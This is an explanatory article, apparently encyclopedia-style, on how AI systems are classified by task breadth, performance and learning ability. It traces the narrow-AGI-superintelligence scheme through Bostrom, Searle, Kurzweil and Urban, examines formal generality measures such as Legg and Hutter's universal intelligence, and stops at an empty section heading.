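# Classifying AI systems by breadth of task and learning ability

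## What is being classified: tasks, performance, breadth and learning

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do, how well they do each kind, and how easily they learn new ones. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any person but can do almost nothing else. A modern chatbot drafts contracts, writes software and explains tax rules, though it does some of this work expertly and some badly. Researchers, regulators and journalists sort such systems into classes, of which the best known are narrow AI (competent at one task or a small family of tasks), artificial general intelligence or AGI (about as broad and capable as a person) and superintelligence (beyond people in nearly everything). The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of superintelligence, but the three-part sequence has no single author.

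The split between narrow and general AI is as old as the field, according to *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter of the 2021 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The chapter describes narrow AI as meant to excel at specific tasks and general AI as meant to have the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. "Flexibility" can mean either having many skills already or being able to learn new ones quickly. An employer might care whether a worker has practiced six trades or can learn a new one in a month.

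### Four terms

A *task* is a piece of work with a way of telling success from failure. Adding up a restaurant bill is a task, since the total is right or wrong. So is parking between two cars without touching either. "Being good with people" is not a task until someone defines what counts as doing it well. Cooking dinner might be one task or a dozen, depending on whether chopping, timing and seasoning count separately, so the number of tasks a system can do depends on how they are divided.

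*Performance* is how well a system does a given task, usually in comparison with a stated group of people. The choice of group matters because "better than humans" could describe a chess program that beats the best player in an office or one that beats the world champion.

*Breadth*, or generality, is the range of different tasks on which a system reaches a stated standard. A handyman who can fix a faucet, hang a door and rewire a lamp has more breadth than a watchmaker. But if the work must pass a professional inspection, the handyman may meet the standard only when hanging doors. Measuring breadth therefore requires choosing a level of performance first, and people who choose different levels may report different breadths for the same system.

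*Learning ability* is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience or instruction. If two beginners each take ten driving lessons and only one passes the test, that one gained more from the same lessons. A taxi driver with thirty years of experience drives better than either, but most people would reach that level with as much practice, so the taxi driver's skill is poor evidence of quick learning. Several researchers have proposed formal measures that compare skill with the experience used to acquire it.

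### Where learning happens

In AI the word "learning" covers three processes that take place at different times and differ in how long their effects last.

Developers do most of the work on a system before releasing it. In *training*, a computer adjusts a neural network's parameters (also called weights), the millions or billions of stored numbers that determine what the network does with its input. AI100 describes the main methods. Supervised learning uses examples that people have labeled, such as photographs labeled with the objects they show. Reinforcement learning uses a reward signal, such as a point for each game won. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data itself. For example, the computer hides a word in a sentence, the network guesses it, and the computer compares the guess with the hidden word. A developer can then "fine-tune" the network for a particular job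 on a smaller set of examples. Eventually the developer stops adjusting the parameters and releases them as they are.

*In-context learning* means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, the text that a user or a company feeds into a model, with no change to the model's stored numbers. For example, if a prompt contains five customer complaints, each marked with a department's private code, and a sixth that is unmarked, a good language model will code the sixth. It can't do this in a new conversation without the examples.

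Facts can also enter this way. The programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog part of the standing instructions that the AI company Anthropic gives to its language model Claude Opus 5. The passage concerns export controls and a suspension of access, which happened after the period covered by the model's training data, and it states that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Without the notice, the model would have to search for the information.

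*Continual learning* means gaining lasting skills or knowledge after deployment. People do it all the time. Neural networks do it badly, because training on a new task tends to overwrite what the network needed for old ones, which researchers call catastrophic interference or simply forgetting. Retraining on all the data, old and new, can prevent this, but it requires keeping the old data and paying for the computing each time.

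Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied continual learning at the engineering company Bosch. Over five years, the data grew to cover 25 product configurations. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones still in production, and high-volume manufacturing generates too much sensor data to keep it all. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The models did only one narrow job, predicting maintenance needs, so a system can learn continually and still have very little breadth.

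Some cases of continual learning are borderline. A chatbot that saves notes about its user and pastes them into later prompts retains knowledge, though its network never changes. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's Center for Data Science, describes a world model (a network that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action) that Ying Wang and colleagues built for robots. During planning, it adjusts to surprises such as a change of lighting or an object lighter than expected. Whether that counts as continual learning depends on whether the adjustment lasts beyond the current task. A developer who retrains a model and sells the result under a new version number has improved the product line but left the old version unchanged.

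### The test systems

Eight real systems, from a calculator to a language model of November 2026, give a classification a fair amount to cope with.

A pocket calculator does arithmetic using rules its engineers built into the circuit, and it does not learn. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. It searched 100 to 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had largely written and tuned by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

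AlphaZero, which the London laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind gave it the rules and trained it by reinforcement learning on games against itself, about 44 million of them for chess. DeepMind did not give the rules to MuZero, its 2019 system, which learns a model of how each game works by playing it. DeepMind applied MuZero to the same three board games and to 57 Atari video games.

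Both programs look broader than they are. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the AlphaZero network that plays chess cannot play Go. AlphaGo, the ancestor of both programs, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. AI100 made the same point about it, noting that DeepMind had a general method for producing a player but that AlphaGo itself could only play Go.

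AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained the 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, mainly on the roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. At that year's international assessment of such programs, many of its predictions were nearly as accurate as experiments.

In 2022, by contrast, DeepMind trained Gato, one network with a single set of weights, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding a conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned by imitating recorded examples, many of them produced by specialized programs. It reached at least half of the expert's score on about 450 of the tasks. A higher threshold gives a lower count, so Gato's measured breadth depends on the performance required. DeepMind had hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a few demonstrations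 in the prompt, but the demonstrations were too long to fit, so the researchers fine-tuned the network instead.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, announced in 2019, to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. The researchers then found that the model could also answer questions, summarize and translate a little, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. To get translations, they put pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt, an early, weak example of in-context learning.

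Here, Claude Fable 5.2 represents the frontier models of late 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the release announcement of November 9, reports that in testing the model helped to design three working electronic devices and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal form in 30 hours. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists software engineering, financial analysis, scientific research and hardware design among its uses. The model's scores on that page vary widely, from 89.3 percent on a test of operating a computer to 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. Without people's scores on the same tests, these two figures do not show which ability is closer to a person's.

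Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Fable 5.1, describes training on public internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, followed by further training to make the model behave as an assistant. That version's knowledge stops in June 2026, though the card dates from September. Anthropic has released improvements as new numbered versions, 5.1 and then 5.2, and nothing in its documents suggests that a released version changes its own weights while in use.

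| System | Training by the developer | In-context learning | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | None | No | No |
| Deep Blue | Very little; mostly hand-built | No | No |
| AlphaZero | Self-play, one network per game | No | No |
| MuZero | Play without the rules, one network per game | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | Known protein structures | No | No |
| Gato | Recorded examples of 604 tasks | Barely; new tasks needed fine-tuning | No |
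| GPT-2 | Web text | Weak | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Text and other data, then training as an assistant | Strong | None known |

Judged only on continual learning, the last column, the most capable model in the table belongs in the same class as the calculator. AlphaZero and MuZero could have kept improving for as long as DeepMind trained them, but a finished copy plays its thousandth match with the same network as its first.

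Fable 5.2 could also fall into different classes depending on whether the system being classified is the underlying model, the public product or a team of models working together. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, open only to approved organizations. On the public version, Anthropic automatically passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, so a biologist may find the product narrower than the underlying model. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are helper models that each take on part of a job.

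### Switches, ladders and matrices

People classify AI systems for different purposes, and a classification that suits one purpose may be useless for another. A company comparing two products wants fine distinctions on the few jobs it needs done. Forecasters want a category that will still be meaningful in ten years, so that their predictions about when systems will reach it can be scored. Regulators want a line that a court can apply, and the public needs a short term that does not mislead.

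In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed classifications made to decide which systems an organization's ethical rules should cover. They hold that a good classification should include neither too much nor too little for its purpose, be easy for non-experts to apply, and stay usable as the technology changes. These aims conflict, and the three forms of classification they found in the literature balance them differently.

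A *switch* classifies a system as either in or out. The example that Mökander and colleagues use comes from the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards. Its 2020 definition covers any computer-controlled system that acts with some autonomy, makes decisions by independent inference and succeeds in "adapting to its context". A switch is easy to remember, but it can easily misclassify borderline systems. The calculator is plainly out. But if "adapting" means continual learning, all eight test systems are out, including Claude Fable 5.2. If in-context learning is enough, Fable is in and AlphaFold is still out. If adapting only means responding suitably to each new situation, even Deep Blue arguably qualifies, since it worked out a new reply to every position Kasparov gave it.

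A *ladder* has ordered levels. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed one in 2019 with five rungs, running from applications with negligible potential for harm, which would need no special measures, to those with untenable potential, which the state would ban in whole or in part. The rung depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The ladders in this review rank risk, which is a poor guide to ability. AlphaZero plays Go better than any person but would probably be on the bottom rung, well below a crude program that sifts job applications. Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence also form a ladder, but it ranks ability.

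A *matrix* records several properties at once. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published one in 2022 that describes a system by its context, data and input, model, and task and output, each with subdivisions. A matrix is the most informative of the three shapes, but filling it in takes a lot of staff time, and its categories are likely to become outdated as the technology changes.

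Mökander and colleagues point out that a switch is a ladder with two rungs, and a ladder is a matrix with a single property. Lawmakers can also combine these approaches. The European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act first used a broad definition to determine what counted as AI, then sorted the systems that met it by risk.

A ladder of ability works as long as the properties that matter rise together, but breadth and performance do not rise together in the test systems. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes better than any unaided person could but does nothing else, while Gato handles hundreds of tasks, many of them poorly. Ranking one above the other requires deciding whether breadth or performance matters more. A two-axis grid, with breadth on one axis and performance on the other, can record both properties without ranking the two systems.

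## Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence in Bostrom's work and in popular use

Nick Bostrom, for years a philosopher at Oxford, wrote about superintelligence, contrasted narrow with general competence, and argued that machines would pass quickly from human level to something far beyond it. Many people credit him with the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, but other people supplied most of the remaining vocabulary, and a blogger put the terms in the order the public knows.

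### Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual can, he did not regard them as intellects, and they do worse than a single human brain in many fields, such as holding a live conversation.

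In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tentatively defined superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". A chapter later, he described it as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019) quotes this second version in a Gresham College lecture and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks explains that the definition has to cover many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

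Each version of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets a standard for both performance and breadth, but the differences in wording could change which systems qualify. A machine that did science, engineering and law far better than any expert but had very poor social skills would not meet the 1998 definition, which lists social skills, but it might meet the 2014 restatement.

Bostrom also described three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, an installment of an online reading guide to the book, summarizes them:

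- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at jobs that split into parts which can run side by side.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't.

In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would finish only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom held that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, though any of them could eventually create the others and so do the same things indirectly.

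Two of the forms go back to the 1990s, when Bostrom was already using "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with roughly human abilities but much greater speed. *FAQ*, a transhumanist document from 1998, contrasts this with strong superintelligence, which is also qualitatively better than human intelligence. It gives the example of a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human brain however much it was sped up, but adds that the distinction may not be clear-cut.

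Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes companies, although they seem to fit the collective form, because it requires the group to far outperform every existing thinking system across many general domains. Claude Fable 5.2, coordinating a thousand subagents, has the structure of a collective superintelligence, but that structure alone doesn't meet this standard.

A superintelligence can outperform people without handling a wider range of tasks. A speed superintelligence does the same tasks as a person but faster, whereas a quality superintelligence succeeds at tasks where every person fails.

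### The bee, the beaver and the typical human

Bostrom wrote about general intelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an emerging term for "real" AI. They report an emerging consensus that existing programs lacked generality. Deep Blue, for example, was the world's best chess player but could not even play checkers.

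Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare narrow AI programs to animals. A bee builds hives but not dams, and a beaver builds dams but can't learn to build a hive. A human can learn to do both by watching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that even human intelligence is truly general, since people are better at some mental tasks than others, but they say it applies much more widely than that of other animals.

The comparison shifts from breadth to learning ability without an explicit transition. Deep Blue lacks breadth because it has only one skill, but the human's advantage over the beaver is the ability to learn a skill by watching. A person who has never seen a hive or a dam may be unable to build either and would still count as general in this second sense.

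For a survey of experts in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom needed a category whose arrival respondents could date. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided "human-level intelligence" because it was elusive and provoked resistance, and "artificial general intelligence" because it would have associated the questionnaire with one group of researchers. They also thought it unclear whether intelligence can be compared as "more" or "less" on a single dimension.

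One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought they should perhaps have explained "most" as well, since it could refer to most existing professions or to the professions in which most people work. A machine that could replace every driver, farm worker and shop assistant might qualify only on the second reading.

The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2040. Respondents also estimated how soon after HLMI machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. Both questions cover the same range of work, but the second requires higher performance. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and 75 percent within thirty.

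The 75 percent figure depends a good deal on who replied. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford, one organized and the other hosted by the authors. The median was 90 percent among these attendees and 50 percent among the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited authors in AI.

### Where "strong", "narrow" and "general" came from

"Strong AI" originally meant the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in 1980 and contrasted it with "weak AI", the more modest view that programs are useful tools for studying minds. He attacked the strong claim with a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols to write answers that convince Chinese speakers outside. Searle argued that the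 person understands none of the answers, even though they are fluent.

Strong AI in Searle's sense depends on understanding, regardless of breadth, so even a program that did every job on Earth would not confirm it if the program understood nothing. But later writers reused his terms for levels of ability. The encyclopedia article *Weak artificial intelligence* lists general intelligence, superintelligence and consciousness as possible meanings of "strong AI". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* uses "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms, while Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* includes a warning not to confuse the weak-AI hypothesis with narrow AI.

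The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did much to popularize the term "narrow AI". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used it for programs that perform a specific, useful function that once required human intelligence, and do so at least as well as people. A program that played chess badly would therefore not count as narrow AI.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation. The phrase attracted little notice. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, independently suggested the same words to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as the title for a collection of papers on broadly intelligent machines. The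 book appeared in 2007. In *Superintelligence*, an essay replying to Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) remarks that others have called the same thing strong AI.

### Tim Urban's three "calibers"

In *The AI Revolution*, a two-part blog essay for general readers from January 2015, Urban (2015) put these terms on one scale of three "calibers" of AI. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) specializes in one area. AGI is as smart as a person across the board and can perform any intellectual task a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) ranges from slightly smarter than a person to trillions of times smarter. Urban describes the AI revolution as the road from ANI to ASI.

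Urban gives "weak AI" as another name for ANI and "strong AI" as another name for AGI, which turns Searle's distinction about minds into one between two levels of ability. He cites Bostrom only for the highest level, superintelligence, quoting the 1998 definition. Urban's superintelligence can be "just a little smarter", although Bostrom's definition requires it to be *much* smarter than the best human brains.

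The second part, which Wait But Why (2015) published the same month, added dates to the ladder. Urban took 2040 for AGI from Müller and Bostrom's survey. A footnote expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", as Bostrom's own book had done, and equates it with AGI. But the experts had estimated when a machine would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard than Urban's "any intellectual task". Urban guessed from their answers about the next step that superintelligence would follow 20 years later, in 2060. He called the figures speculative. He also drew a staircase with animals, people and superintelligent machines on successive steps, and admitted in another footnote that the animals' positions were a rough guess not based on numerical data.

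| Source | Category | Standard of performance | Required breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | Much smarter than the best human brains | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superintelligence | Greatly exceeds humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom, 2014, restated | Superintelligence | Greatly outperforms the best current minds | Many very general domains |
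| Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | At least equal to a typical human | Most professions |
| Müller and Bostrom | The step after HLMI | Greatly surpasses every human | Most professions |
| Urban | AGI | As smart as a human | Any intellectual task |
| Urban | ASI | A little to trillions of times smarter than a human | Across the board |

Urban's essays reached a large audience, partly through organizations concerned with AI's dangers. Guan (2015) called them "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a notice on the Future of Life Institute's website. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded an audio version of the first part. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported on a talk in which Urban explained the three categories. An introductory page from Brown University classifies today's AI as ANI, and SlashGear's *How Close Are We To AI Superintelligence?*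 (2025 or later) classifies everything from chatbots to self-driving cars the same way.

### How much of the sequence is Bostrom's

The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that contrasts narrow and general systems. Bostrom notes that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic and chess programs are better at chess, but he sees further and more profound issues only in machines with enough general intelligence to replace humans "across the board". The passage distinguishes two kinds of machine but does not lay out stages for products to pass through.

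Bostrom contributed more to the upper part of the sequence. In the 1998 paper he argued that superintelligence would follow human-level AI fairly soon, because AIs would help build better AIs, which would in turn help build even better ones. Even without better software, faster chips would make the same AI think faster, and a skill learned by one AI could be copied into others without repeating the training. Large investments would also follow, since each improvement beyond human level would be so valuable.

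In a 2008 postscript to the earlier paper, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He wrote in 2009 that the transition might be abrupt or gradual, in his answer to *What Will Change Everything?*, that year's edition of Edge's annual question to scientists and thinkers.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good had described both such a feedback loop and the idea that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. According to *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *Superintelligence* was not meant to be deeply original, and its contribution was to bring the rigor of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. Bostrom seems to deserve credit for the usual definition of superintelligence and for an influential argument for expecting it soon after human-level AI. The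 use of three levels to sort all AI comes largely from Urban.

### Three premises, tested

People who use the ladder seldom state its assumptions. One is that nothing important lies between narrow and general AI. The calculator, Deep Blue and AlphaFold 2 are clearly narrow, and so are AlphaZero and MuZero if each trained network counts as a system. But Gato does not specialize in one area, as Urban's definition of ANI requires, and it cannot perform every intellectual task that a person can. GPT-2, which could translate and summarize a little, also fits neither definition. Anyone using only these two categories must group Gato with either the calculator or human beings.

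Frontier language models cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. Popular guides call every chatbot narrow, but Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four scholars at its San Diego campus concluded that current large language models already constitute AGI by reasonable standards. The scholars define breadth as ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and treat depth separately. Both sides are describing much the same kind of product. Fable 5.2 is far too broad for Urban's ANI, but its score of 41.3 percent on a test of remote knowledge work makes it hard to say that it can do everything an office worker can. Almost no systems fell between Urban's two categories in January 2015, so his assumption caused few problems then.

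The ladder also implies that breadth and performance rise together, because each rung requires more of both. AlphaFold 2, Gato and the calculator contradict this. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes Deep Blue and AlphaFold as a "narrow version of superhuman intelligence", which combines the bottom rung with the top one.

Bostrom was aware of the problem. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an earlier part of the reading guide, summarizes his remark that board games, which people find hard, turned out to be easy for AI, while identifying objects, which people find easy, was hard. The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further and rejects a single scale of intelligence. He proposes a space of many dimensions in which some minds are complex and others are simpler but more extreme.

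A system's performance can be uneven even within one game. AI Impacts, a research group, lists AlphaZero as better than the best human players at chess, shogi and Go after less than eight hours of training on each. It also notes that in 2022 researchers used machine learning to find strategies that people can use to beat the best Go programs.

Still, the assumption that a system's range of tasks and the quality of its work increase together describes language models fairly well. Both grew greatly between GPT-2 and Fable 5.2. Someone who knew only chatbots would have little reason to doubt the assumption. AlphaFold is a reason to doubt it, because it does excellent work on a narrow range of tasks.

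The third assumption, that the stages come in order, is partly right. Calculators and chess programs came before systems that could write an essay and debug a program. But developers kept building narrow systems after broader ones appeared. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came out a year after GPT-2 and is much narrower. Developers also didn't create broad systems by adding tasks to narrow ones such as Deep Blue.

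The order of the top two categories, AGI and superintelligence, is more doubtful. Machines exceeded people at arithmetic long before they matched people at conversation, so a system that reaches the human standard on its weakest task will probably be far above it on many others. For example, if the last thing a model learns to do as well as a typical manager is to run a year-long project without help, it may by then already write software and prove theorems better than nearly anyone. There might never be a machine that is merely "human-level" at everything, and AGI could turn out to be a threshold that systems cross rather than a separate stage before superintelligence. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, objects more radically that many specialized services could together provide superhuman abilities without any one of them being an AGI.

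### The case for the scheme

Despite these problems, the distinction between narrow and general intelligence reflects a real difference. People can drive cars, raise children and do algebra, and some have walked on the Moon, though none of their ancestors faced a vacuum. No other animal has a comparable range. The bee is perhaps a poor example of an animal that cannot learn, since researchers in London reported in 2017 that bumblebees could learn to roll a ball to a target by watching another bee. But the gap between humans and other animals remains very large, and putting Deep Blue and a human in the same class because both play excellent chess would obscure how much more a human can do.

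Bostrom and Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for distinguishing narrow from general AI, which is that general systems are harder to make safe. Engineers who design a nuclear reactor can list what might go wrong, such as a stuck valve or a failed computer, and prepare for each event. Deep Blue's programmers could not plan its moves this way, because a machine limited to moves they had chosen would have played no better than they did. But they knew that it would only choose chess moves. The designers of a general system would have to make it safe in situations that neither they nor its users had imagined.

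Bostrom's argument about risk also needs only the distinction between superintelligence and everything else. The computer scientist Ernest Davis summarizes the argument in his critical *Review of SuperIntelligence*. By his account, Bostrom argues that an AI of roughly human intelligence will sooner or later exist, that an almost omnipotent superintelligence will follow fairly soon, and that the results may well be disastrous, so finding a way to give such a machine a sense of morality is a top priority. Davis disputes several steps, particularly the claim that ethical behavior would be especially hard to build in. None of the steps depends on whether Gato is narrow or general, or on whether AlphaFold ranks above GPT-2.

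Bostrom's argument about the dangers of superintelligence may not depend on all the breadth in his definition. A machine that far surpassed people at research, persuasion and breaking into computers could be very dangerous even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing novels or cooking.

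## Breadth of task: how it can be counted and why the count is disputed

The obvious way to measure a system's breadth is to count the tasks it does to a stated standard. But people can divide the same work into almost any number of tasks.

The number of tasks a system performs depends on how tasks are divided. GPT-2 performs one task if predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) counts as one. It performs many if answering questions, summarizing articles and translating between each pair of languages count separately, although it does all of these by continuing a text. AlphaZero plays three games, or one if each trained network is counted as its own system, but winning two-player board games in which nothing is hidden could also count as a single task. A pocket calculator performs one task if arithmetic is a single task, four if each operation is separate, and ten quadrillion for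 subtraction alone if every pair of whole numbers that fits on an eight-digit display is separate.

Calling GPT-2 a one-task system is misleading, because predicting text well can require almost any kind of knowledge. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) discusses this property of text prediction when describing a proposal to test AI by how well it compresses text. The better a program predicts the next character, the fewer bits it needs to store the text. The paper reports that the best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English. People's predictions were equivalent to about 1 bit, because people also use their knowledge of the world and follow the argument. A program that predicted dialogue extremely well could hold a conversation like a person.

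A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, took this reasoning to its limit, arguing that there is only one "area" to be good at because every prediction problem can in principle be turned into predicting zeros and ones. The post's author objected that people don't learn social life by predicting bits.

Regrouping the tasks can reverse a comparison between two systems. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an invented example. Two systems take six tests of four questions each, and both get 15 of the 24 questions right. The first gets two or three right on every test, while the second is nearly perfect on four tests and gets nothing right on the other two, so the first looks broader. When the same questions are sorted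 into four subjects instead, the first system fails every question in one subject, and the second looks broader.

### Summing over every environment

Legg and Hutter tried to include all tasks so that they wouldn't have to choose among them. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action.

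In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and receives a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent agent would change its guess after noticing that the coins were biased. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, test or problem can take this form.

Their measure, *universal intelligence*, is a weighted sum:

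Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The sum includes every environment a computer could simulate. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

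Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description about one in a million. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favored simple ones because intelligent reasoners prefer simple explanations. Most people, for example, continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

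The weighting also handles the counting problem fairly well. Specifying one of a million chess positions as a starting point takes about 20 more bits than describing chess alone, so each position would have roughly a millionth of the weight of chess. Someone who split chess into a million tasks would therefore gain little.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but that environment is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and it earns almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program scores higher because it can learn to earn a little reward in many simple environments. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to work out what earns rewards there, so universal intelligence combines breadth and learning ability in a single number.

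Nobody can calculate that number for a real system. One could look for the shortest program that produces a given output by trying all programs in order of length, but some would run for a very long time and others would never stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones will never stop (the halting problem), so the search can't rule out that a short program still running will eventually produce the output. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as a major limitation of the definition and suggests a substitute weighting, the Speed Prior, which favors environments that a computer can simulate quickly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also treats the original definition as theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

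Legg and Hutter accept this. They wanted a definition, and they expected practical tests to approximate it with a finite sample of environments. K also depends on the programming language, which is a more awkward problem. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments and Deep Blue's score would rise. Changing the language alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, but they concede that it can change which of two agents ranks higher.

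### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start with difficulty, asking how hard the problems are that a system can solve and whether it also solves the easier ones. A system that solves only easy problems can be general in this sense if it solves all of them.

Their method plots a system's success rate at each level of difficulty. *Capability*, Ψ, is the area under the curve. *Spread*, S, measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, where the system solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it. *Generality* is 1/S. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, then:

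Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

M is larger when more of the successes are on hard problems. If the success rate drops from 1 to 0 at a single level of difficulty, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. System A solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above it. System B solves half the problems at every level.

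| | Capability (Ψ) | M | Spread (S) | Generality (1/S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | 12.5 | √(25 − 25) = 0 | Infinite |
| System B | 5 | 25 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 |

A and B have equal totals, but only A's failures are predictable. If A solves a problem, it will also solve any easier one. B solves some of the hardest problems but fails half of the trivial ones, perhaps because it uses tricks that work only on certain kinds of problems.

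Real programs can behave like B. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 programs on letter series such as *a, d, g, j*, which continues with *m*. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved hard series that had regular steps but missed easy ones that followed another pattern. But in a different test, where simple learning programs and people had similar capability, the programs were more general.

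This metric removes the need to sort problems into subjects, but it requires a scale of difficulty, and different scales can give different results. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated 419 programs that identify species of iris, the most general program was of a different type on each of two difficulty scales. The choice of scale matters even more when comparing people with machines, because multiplying ten-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator.

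Generality in this sense also differs from breadth, because it measures how evenly a system succeeds on a collection of problems that someone has to choose. On a test of only arithmetic, a calculator could get a perfect score for generality, since it solves every problem that fits on its display and no others.

### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

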